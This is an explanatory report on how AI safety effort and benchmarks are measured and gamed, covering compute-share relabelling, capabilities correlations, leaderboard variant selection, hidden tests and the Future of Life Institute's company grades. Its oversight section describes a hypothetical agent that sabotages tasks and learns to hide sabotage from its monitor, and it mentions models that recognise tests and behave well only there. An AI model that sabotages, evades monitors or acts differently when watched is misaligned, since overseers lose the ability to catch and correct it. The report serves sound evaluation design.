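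A company that wants to look good can nearly triple its figure by choosing the last row, without moving a single chip.

If the company relabels 4 percentage points of capabilities R&D as non-capabilities R&D, the non-capabilities figure doubles to 8%, while the capabilities figure falls by only a sixteenth, from 64% to 60%. The capabilities figure is therefore a much safer target. Relabelling 4 points could easily fool a journalist who ranks companies by non-capabilities R&D, but it would not satisfy a regulator who demands that the capabilities figure fall to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown.

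### Sampling the small category

To make such relabelling riskier, Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Suppose a company has 99 small, genuine safety projects and one huge mislabelled project that uses half the category's compute. A sample of 30 would miss the huge project 70% of the time if every project were equally likely to be chosen, but practically never if the choice is weighted by compute.

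If 5% of the category's compute is mislabelled, 30 draws have a 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%, chance of missing it entirely. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 59 draws. But 5% of a category that holds 4% of all compute is only 0.2% of the company's compute, so the amounts the sample misses would mostly be too small to have much effect on a slowdown.

This calculation assumes that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. But the company writes the descriptions and can describe an ordinary project in safety terms. The table gives the chance that readers find no mislabelled projects in 30 draws if they recognise only some of those they see.

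| Mislabelled share of the category | Readers recognise all | Readers recognise half | Readers recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 47% | 86% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 4% | 55% |
| 50% | Almost zero | 0.02% | 21% |

If readers recognise only one mislabelled project in ten, a company that has mislabelled half the category is as likely to escape detection as one that has mislabelled 5% of it and faces readers who catch every case. Better descriptions may therefore help more than a larger sample. They could include what the experiment changed, which model it used and whether the company later adopted the result in a product. An auditor with access to the code could also check some of the 30 sampled projects against what the chips ran.

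Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They note that companies could do capabilities work on unlogged compute, or under a label that conceals its purpose, even "without explicit deception". Staff could also hide work from their own leaders. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to evade the rules.

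That figure comes from argument rather than a trial inside a company. It depends on auditors being able to find nearly all the compute a company uses, wherever it is, and to tell capabilities work from other work. It is also much more useful for checking capabilities work than safety work. If the error is 6 percentage points of all compute, capabilities R&D in the example would be between 58% and 70%, accurate enough to confirm a cut to 20%. Non-capabilities R&D would be between zero and 10%.

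### Work that helps both safety and capabilities

Much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its coding tests makes it both safer and a better programmer. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are hard to classify, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can greatly improve capabilities with compute classified as safety.

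Critics can reply that the strict rule penalises useful safety work. Under a cap on capabilities compute, a project that helps both safety and capabilities would compete with ordinary training runs for limited chips, while a less valuable project that helps only safety would not. Researchers would also have a reason not to look for commercial uses of their methods, or not to mention any they found. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and if so, the rule would exclude most of what safety researchers do.

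The strict rule still seems right for verifying a slowdown. A training run that makes a model more capable does so regardless of its purpose, and a looser rule would give every team a reason to find some safety benefit in its work. The rule is much less suitable for judging how much a company cares about safety. "Non-capabilities" compute leaves out valuable safety work and can include work unrelated to safety, since the work only has to add little to capabilities. A third line for mixed work would help with both uses, because the regulator could add it to capabilities and a funder could ask what it included.

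The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the classification. Its proposal would require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code, or donate the compute to safety nonprofits. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies would keep their best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, so the research might be less relevant to the systems that matter.

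Publishing compute allocations also doesn't stop safety research from advancing capabilities. In one AI Futures Project scenario, 70% of compute goes to customers, 25% to safety and 5% to capabilities. The scenario assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective compute for capabilities. A regulator who looked only at the official 5% would expect a much sharper slowdown than the one in the scenario.

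### What a minimum share would buy

Even a perfectly measured share is only an input, and nobody knows how much safety a given amount of compute produces. Gan, an economist, has built a model of this relationship. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the monthly risk of losing control of AI. The total risk at full speed is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present as an estimate.

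The pace of safety learning, relative to its pace at a 5% share, is

½ + ½√(*s*/5%),

where *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. At a 5% share, knowledge halves the risk at a given capability and pace of progress about every 8 months. At 10% it takes 6.7 months, at 25% about 5, and with all compute in safety research 2.9. Five times as much safety compute thus raises the pace of learning by only about 60%.

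Gan lets customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, which allows a constant safety share of nearly 15%. If the company instead uses more of the safety compute early, the total risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when Gan assumes a lower starting risk. Early work reduces risk more because what researchers learn protects every later model.

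Requiring a minimum share of compute or money for safety reduces risk less when most safety learning would happen anyway, or when safety research is less productive than expected. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of risk. Fixing the share keeps development on schedule and lets the remaining risk vary, whereas a limit on risk would force the company to slow down if its safety research turned out to be weak.

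The effect of safety compute also depends on where it comes from. Taking it from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays each new model. The delay gives safety researchers more time before the new model arrives but also prolongs exposure to the current one. In Gan's main case, a unit of safety compute removes 25% more risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Customers may still lose more when it comes from capability research, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will eventually free up.

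All these results assume that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the division. If a company reports a 15% safety share but a third of it is other work relabelled as safety, the real share is 10%, and the time needed to halve the risk is 6.7 months instead of 5.9. If the relabelled 5 points go to capability research and come out of the compute used to serve customers, Gan's equations imply that capability research would also run about 5% faster than without the rule.

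This helps explain why the AI Futures Project recommends the opposite timing. It would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rule was producing safety research. Gan's case for using compute early assumes that it goes to safety. The two recommendations are compatible if companies begin the 5% trial well before the dangerous period, so that regulators can trust that compute labeled as safety is used for safety by the time early research matters most.

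## Scoring models on safety and oversight benchmarks

Shares of compute and money measure only inputs. Benchmarks test the models themselves, but a rising score can mislead in two different ways.

Some benchmarks measured general ability from the start. A truthfulness test made of difficult factual questions favours models that know more, whether or not anyone has worked on honesty. Other benchmarks were sound until developers tuned models to them. A set of 500 harmful requests may be a fair test of a model's refusals at first, then lose its value once developers train on those requests. Writing new requests would repair the refusal test, at least for a while, but new factual questions in the truthfulness test would still reward knowledge.

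### Measuring a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues devised a check for the first fault. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark of general ability, such as tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.

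Next they find the first principal component, which is the set of benchmark weights (with squares that add up to 1) that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. Each model's total is its capabilities score. This score works as a gauge of general ability because models that do well on one ability test usually do well on the others. Finally, they use Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on a safety benchmark. The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

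In a hypothetical case, five models are scored on two ability tests and two safety tests. One of the safety tests, the jailbreak test, measures how well a model resists prompts written to get around its refusals.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.04 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 35 | −0.50 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 25 | −0.42 | 40 | 35 |
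| D | 70 | 45 | 0.92 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.04 | 70 | 50 |

When two ability tests are positively correlated, the first principal component always weights both equally, at 1/√2. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.59 in maths, so its capabilities score is (0.71 + 0.59)/√2, or 0.92.

Spearman's correlation for *n* models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

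where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreak resistance, Σ*d*² is 26 and ρ is −0.3. The truthfulness test seems to follow ability closely, and the jailbreak test does not.

Five models are far too few to judge a real benchmark, though they are enough to show the arithmetic. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

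### Results for 26 chat models

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models and 12 ability benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the ability scores. They report correlations as percentages, so a correlation of 0.8 appears as 80%, and they reverse scores where necessary so that higher always means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
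|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by language models | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 62.1% |
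| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite a manipulative prompt | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

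The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench follows general ability about as well as an ordinary ability test does. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score as less safe. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general ability or training compute, which leaves them open to safety-washing.

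A benchmark's correlation is hard to guess from its name. Among tests of robustness to hostile inputs, the correlation was 81.5% for one made of questions that had fooled earlier models and −28.4% for one that appends a computer-generated string to harmful requests.

How closely a calibration score tracks accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it adds a refinement term to the squared calibration error. For answers that are right with probability *p*, this term is *p*(1 − *p*).

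A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time has a Brier score of 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Lower scores are better, and the overconfident model scores much lower because it is more accurate. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays roughly the same.

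### Repeats with later models

The 26 models include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which are now old, so the percentages above may not hold for current systems. Later studies support the general finding but complicate it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 ability and safety benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. They asked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order, rather than computing one capabilities score. Ability benchmarks did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Those labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with ability benchmarks than with one another. The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

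One question in the bias benchmark BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, though it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already noticed companies using a version of BBQ that its creators intended only as a comparison for the real test.

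Capabilities correlations can also change with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. This rate had a correlation of −0.44 with a knowledge score across 21 models, but −0.16 across 40. The uncertainty is large enough that the true relationship may not have changed. Anyone who publishes a capabilities correlation should list the models and repeat the calculation as new ones come out.

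### Whether a gain from scale is a safety gain

Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem shrinks anyway as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse. A critic could accept these figures and still object that if a larger model misunderstands fewer instructions, it will cause fewer accidents, and the people it would have harmed are better off regardless of who deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but their argument is about where to direct research.

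Whether the objection holds depends on how the benchmark is used. A hospital choosing between two models wants the one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, whatever the reason. A funder who wants to know whether alignment research is advancing needs the part of the improvement that scale does not explain. Suppose a new model scores 72 on a safety benchmark and its predecessor scored 60. If earlier models gained 10 points for the same rise in capabilities score, safety work accounts for at most about 2 of the 12 points, and those could easily be due to error in the estimated trend.

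A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. The companies with the most compute may have the largest safety teams, in which case ability and safety would rise together even if scale did nothing for safety. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. When they compared only models from the same developer, the correlation between ability and safety averaged near zero (−0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks), while models of similar ability from different developers differed in safety. This evidence is weak because each developer contributed only a few models.

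A more direct method is to apply a safety technique to one model and compare its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using this method once a benchmark becomes popular. In early work on robustness to corrupted inputs, researchers proposed measures that controlled for ability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that did not.

A model can make real safety gains and still become more dangerous overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may count as less safe, because it could produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. The WMDP result in the table above reflects the same problem. A developer may accurately report that a larger model causes fewer accidents but leave out the risk of misuse.

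### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues caution that a low capabilities correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. If funders began to demand low correlations, benchmark makers could meet the demand by writing short, noisy tests. For example, if the property a test measures has a correlation of 0.8 with capabilities, but three-quarters of the variance in the test's scores is random, the expected correlation falls to about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, the boundary of what Ren and colleagues call low. A publisher can detect this noise by splitting the questions in half and checking whether both halves rank the models similarly.

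Scores on refusal tests tend to have low correlations with ability, but a model can do well on these tests by refusing almost everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Scores on two refusal tests correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A developer who reports only the refusal score can present extra caution as better judgement, so developers should report scores on both kinds of test.

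R-Judge illustrates both problems. It tests a model as a monitor by having it label 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a monitor that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this useless monitor beat five of the 21 real models they tested.

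They also calculated two other measures from the same answers. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Specificity would rank as the best safety measure of the three if judged only by its correlation with capabilities, even though a monitor that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe records, so a monitor that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5. It is the hardest of the three to game, but its correlation with MMLU was 0.71.

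A good monitor probably needs general ability, so rejecting every benchmark that correlates highly with it would remove some of the most useful ones. The correlation is more useful for interpreting a rise in the score than for deciding whether to keep the benchmark.

### Tuning a model to a benchmark

The second fault develops once people care about a score. Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

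Developers can train on data that resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a model's training data came from the Arena. The model's win rate on a test set of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), there was no corresponding gain on outside benchmarks. A company sees the prompts whenever its models take part, so it doesn't need to steal the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

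Developers can also test many variants and publish the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but only 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores, which is what a leaderboard would use to rank the models. The second figure was lower because the variants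 agreed less on the smaller benchmark, which supplied 91% of the random variation in the average because it had only 1,319 questions, compared with 14,042 in the larger one. In the example above, a correlation of 0.90 would cut the inflation from 20 points to about 6, but 0.46 would cut it only to about 15.

Using a simulation, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimated that choosing the best of 27 gains 32 to 56 points, depending on how the evaluation was set up. The simulation used a sample of 4,676 Arena matches, and more votes per model would make the gain smaller. Even without hidden selection, many leads are too small to trust. On another leaderboard, Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model beat the model ranked just below it and found that 391 lacked statistical support.

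The Arena's operators dispute the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. It also objects that an example of two identical models rated 1069 and 1054 omitted the margins of error, which overlap. The operators further argue, as quoted in The Decoder, that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

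This defence is partly right. If the variants really differ, choosing the best one gives users a better model, at least by their own votes. But overlapping margins of error don't help the operators' case, since random differences between equally good models are exactly what a company exploits when it publishes only the highest rating. (Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so both sides had an interest.)

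Singh and colleagues propose requiring LMArena to publish every score and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. With three equally good variants and independent errors, the inflation in the example would be about 8 points instead of 20. Discarding the votes used to choose the winner and rating it again on new ones would remove the inflation. LMArena lists only generally available models under the policy it updated in September 2025. This prevents a company from ranking with a version it never releases, but does not by itself limit private testing.

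Developers can also raise a score by tailoring a model to the grader's preferences. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena with a version "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and users who tried the released version were puzzled by its high rank. Automated graders also favor certain kinds of answers. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks are more likely to rank models alike if both use a language model as judge than if both claim to measure the same concept. A developer that learns which answers these judges favor might therefore raise its scores on several unrelated safety tests.

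*AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, reports that several specialised language models judge the responses and that people rate a small percentage of the responses to check the judges. If the judges agree with people less often on one company's models than on the rest, that company may have tuned its models to score well with the judges.

### When the benchmark tests oversight

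An oversight benchmark tests how well people or monitoring systems can understand, check or correct what a model does. Researchers often use GPQA and QuALITY for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. A model's own score on these questions measures its ability, so to measure oversight, a researcher would keep the model and questions fixed and compare how often a non-expert reaches the right answer with and without the oversight method.

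Tuning a model to an oversight benchmark is more dangerous than tuning it to an ordinary safety benchmark, because it can make the model harder to catch. Suppose an AI agent sabotages 50 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 40 of the 50. The developer then trains the agent to avoid setting off the monitor. This training removes some of the sabotage but also teaches the agent to hide the rest.

| | Before training | After training |
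|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged tasks | 50 | 40 |
| Alarms on sabotaged tasks | 40 | 10 |
| Sabotage missed | 10 | 30 |
| Monitor's catch rate on old records | 80% | 80% |

The monitor catches 25% of the new agent's sabotage, and three times as much gets through as with the old agent. The developer can still truthfully report that alarms have fallen by three-quarters and that the monitor catches 80% of the sabotage in its benchmark, which consists of records of the old agent. Researchers have found that some models can recognise when they are being tested and that some forms of training make misbehaviour harder to monitor.

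A developer can also tune the monitor to the benchmark. If researchers planted all the sabotage in a similar style, a monitor trained on those records may learn the style and miss sabotage that looks different. To detect either problem, a tester needs new records from the current agent, including sabotage planted by people who have not seen the old examples.

About half of the records in R-Judge are unsafe, but the proportion may be tiny in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 actions are unsafe and a monitor is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe actions, it catches 90 of the unsafe ones and raises 9,990 false alarms. Its operators might then raise the alarm threshold, and the published catch rate would no longer apply.

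### Hidden, refreshed and randomly drawn tests

A held-out test uses items that the developers being scored cannot see and so cannot train on. Comparing scores on public and held-out items can reveal tuning to the public items. The contest site Kaggle has long worked this way. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that contestants see their scores on one test set during a competition and their scores on another at the end. In one competition, the final scores moved some teams up by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

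Available figures from contests outside AI safety show both that hidden scores are useful and that they are hard to interpret. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a medical-imaging contest entry whose entrants tried about 20 small corrections and kept the best, which improved the public error score by 0.00921 but worsened the hidden one by 0.00025. The public score was still informative, since across 65 comparisons between versions of the entry, changes in the public and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.81 and went in the same direction 45 times.

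*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest for AI agents with two tracks. In the planning track, the average score fell from 54.03 in public evaluation to 42.73 on hidden tasks, though the ranking stayed fairly similar. In the execution track, the average barely changed, from 54.55 to 53.15, but comparing only the averages would miss large changes in individual teams' scores. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, and two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

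That reshuffle could easily be due to chance rather than to anyone tuning to the public tasks. The scores equal 8, 5 and 7 out of 11, which suggests that each test had about 11 tasks, so the leader may have fallen because of three tasks.

A model may also score lower on hidden items because they are harder. A tester can correct for this by running both sets on an older model whose developers never saw the public items. In an invented example, a new model scores 90% on the public items and 78% on the hidden ones, while the older model scores 70% and 66%. If the hidden items lower every model's score by 4 points, the other 8 points of the new model's 12-point drop suggest tuning to the public items. With 500 items in each set, the margin of error on those 8 points is about 7, so one comparison is weak evidence, and comparing against several older models would be better.

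A hidden test does not catch every way of raising a score:

| How the score rises | Does a gap appear between public and hidden scores? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more capable | No | The capabilities correlation |
| The developer trained on the public items | Yes | |
| The developer trained on similar items | Little or none if the hidden items are of the same kind | New kinds of items |
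| The developer chose the best of many variants by public score | Yes | A record of every submission |
| The developer fitted the grader's taste | No if the grader is the same | A different grader or human ratings |
| The model recognises tests | No if the hidden items look equally artificial | Behaviour in ordinary use |

If a company runs its model on its own servers, a tester has to send the hidden test prompts there, and the company can record them. Drawing each test at random from a large pool slows this exposure but doesn't stop it. Suppose each test uses 500 prompts from a pool of 10,000. A company that kept every prompt would have about 40% of the pool after ten tests and about 64% after 20. A model that scores 70% on unseen prompts and 100% on recorded ones would score about 82% on the eleventh test.

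Scores also leak information. A developer who submits 20 variants and sees each one's score on the secret prompts can choose the luckiest, just as the medical-imaging entrants did with their public score. Limiting submissions is therefore as important as keeping the prompts secret.

Replacing the items regularly makes leaked prompts less useful, but somebody has to write and check new ones, and a change in the average score may then reflect the new items rather than the models. Rerunning older models on each new set solves this second problem if they are still available. The reruns need not take much computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips for their whole study, or roughly 21 minutes for each model on each benchmark. Getting access to older models is harder, because companies withdraw them and may change a model without changing its name.

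Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding a benchmark's faults. Desai and colleagues could explain the BBQ result because they could read BBQ's questions, and Wang and colleagues could calculate the score of a monitor that always answers "unsafe" because R-Judge's records and scoring rule were public. A publisher can keep most of the benefit of openness by publishing the scoring rule, a random sample of current items and all retired items. For a monitor, it should also publish how many safe and unsafe records the monitor labelled correctly, not just a single score.

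Even a secret test can mislead if the model recognises that it is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary sessions but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The benchmark's measured rate will be 1%, and replacing the prompts with others in the same style won't change that. Testers can make the items more like real use, for example by adapting real sessions with users' permission. They can also compare the benchmark's rate with the rate found by carefully searching ordinary sessions. If the second rate is much higher, the benchmark is missing misbehaviour, either because the model recognises the tests or because the tests cover the wrong situations.

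## Combining several measures into one index

Developers can game any single benchmark, so publishers often combine several measures into one score or grade, called a composite index. If an index averages ten equally weighted tests, a developer that games one test can raise the total by at most a tenth of the scale. But the developer chooses which test to game, and may find a trick that works on all ten. A composite index is harder to game than its parts only if each part requires a different trick and an easy gain on one part cannot offset failure on another.

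### Choosing, scaling and weighting the parts

The best measures to combine are those that gaming moves in opposite directions. For example, training a model to refuse more requests can raise its score on a test of refusing harmful requests but lower its score on a test of answering harmless ones. Likewise, an index that includes a company's recorded incident rate should also include the share of sessions the company searched for incidents, because searching fewer sessions can lower the recorded rate.

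Next, the publisher has to put the parts on a common scale. A popular method gives the lowest company 0 and the highest 1. Suppose three companies report using 2%, 3% and 4% of their compute for safety. If the middle company relabels another 1% of its compute as safety, its score on this part rises from 0.5 to 1. On a fixed scale from 0 to 20%, the same relabelling would raise it only from 0.15 to 0.20. The popular method also makes each score depend on which other companies are in the index. If a fourth company joins with a share of 12%, the company at 4% drops from 1 to 0.2 without changing anything.

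A company that wants a higher total will look for the part of the index that earns the most points per unit of work, so the weights affect where companies direct their effort. A publisher can give less weight to parts that are easy to game, or keep the weights secret. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to plan, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the total.

### The averaging rule

Suppose an index has two parts. A company scores 0.2 on a hard part, such as how well it could contain a model that tried to escape its control, and cannot raise that score. It scores 0.5 on an easy part, such as how much safety documentation it publishes, and can raise that to 1.0 by publishing more.

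| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (0.2 and 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| After gaming the easy part (0.2 and 1.0) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| After real work on the hard part instead (0.3 and 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.3 |

With the arithmetic mean, gaming raises the company's index by 0.25 and real work raises it by only 0.05, a ratio of five to one. The geometric mean, which for two parts is the square root of their product, narrows the ratio to less than two to one, because a small improvement in a part scored at 0.2 raises the index 2.5 times as much as the same improvement in a part scored at 0.5. If the index is the minimum of the two parts, gaming does not raise it at all.

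The result changes if the easy part starts with the lower score. If the company starts at 0.2 on documents and 0.5 on containment, writing documents until that part reaches 1.0 raises the arithmetic mean from 0.35 to 0.75, the geometric mean from 0.32 to 0.71 and the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5. The minimum rises most in proportion, but it still cannot exceed the containment score, whereas the arithmetic mean ends well above it.

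The minimum of several noisy measures tends to be too low, because it favors measures with downward errors. If a company is equally good on six parts, each measured with an independent random error of 0.1, its minimum will on average be about 0.13 too low. The geometric mean needs a scale with a meaningful zero, because a zero on any one part makes the whole index zero.

### Parts that share a weakness

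Suppose an index consists of five refusal tests, and a developer trains its model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. If every score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the index does too, whether it is the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean or the minimum of the scores. The index is therefore as easy to game as one test, and adding a sixth test of the same kind would not help.

Averaging also does not remove honest errors that the measures share. If five measures each have an error of 10 points, the error of their average is about 4.5 points when the errors are independent, but about 9.2 points when they have a correlation of 0.8.

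Weaknesses can also pass from one index to another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. A broader index of AI companies uses the Center's benchmarks as one of its indicators, so a developer that tunes its model to them raises its score on both indexes.

### The Future of Life Institute's company grades

The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

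| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

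Existential safety is the closest of the six domains to alignment because it covers alignment research, internal monitoring and plans for controlling very capable systems. Companies did worst in this domain, but the arithmetic mean lets them offset low grades here with higher grades in others. Anthropic would gain as much overall by moving from B+ to A in information sharing as by moving from D+ to C in existential safety, and publishing more is surely easier than learning to control a superhuman system.

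A geometric mean would not be a simple fix because an F counts as zero. Applied to the published letter grades, it would give six of the nine companies a total of zero, and Meta would score no higher than Mistral. The institute could avoid this by setting the worst grade above zero, but the ranking would then depend partly on the value it chose.

Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. A company therefore cannot work out which indicator would raise its grade with the least effort, and reviewers can mark down work they recognize as done only for show. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. However, nobody outside can reproduce the grades, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

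Small differences in the totals mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the report gives it a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text. Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud even though Alibaba's letter grade is equal or better in every domain. The totals come from unrounded scores, which evidently put Z.ai slightly ahead.

Every company that answered the survey ranks above every company that did not. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, moving from F to A on that indicator would add about 0.07 to the total, enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba but not to move Mistral up. Answers also help indirectly by providing evidence about practices that companies otherwise keep private. But companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, so the pattern does not prove that answering determined the ranking. xAI failed to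 answer for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth to seventh, but reviewers also criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

According to an AFP story on NDTV, Mistral objected that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that his organization had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

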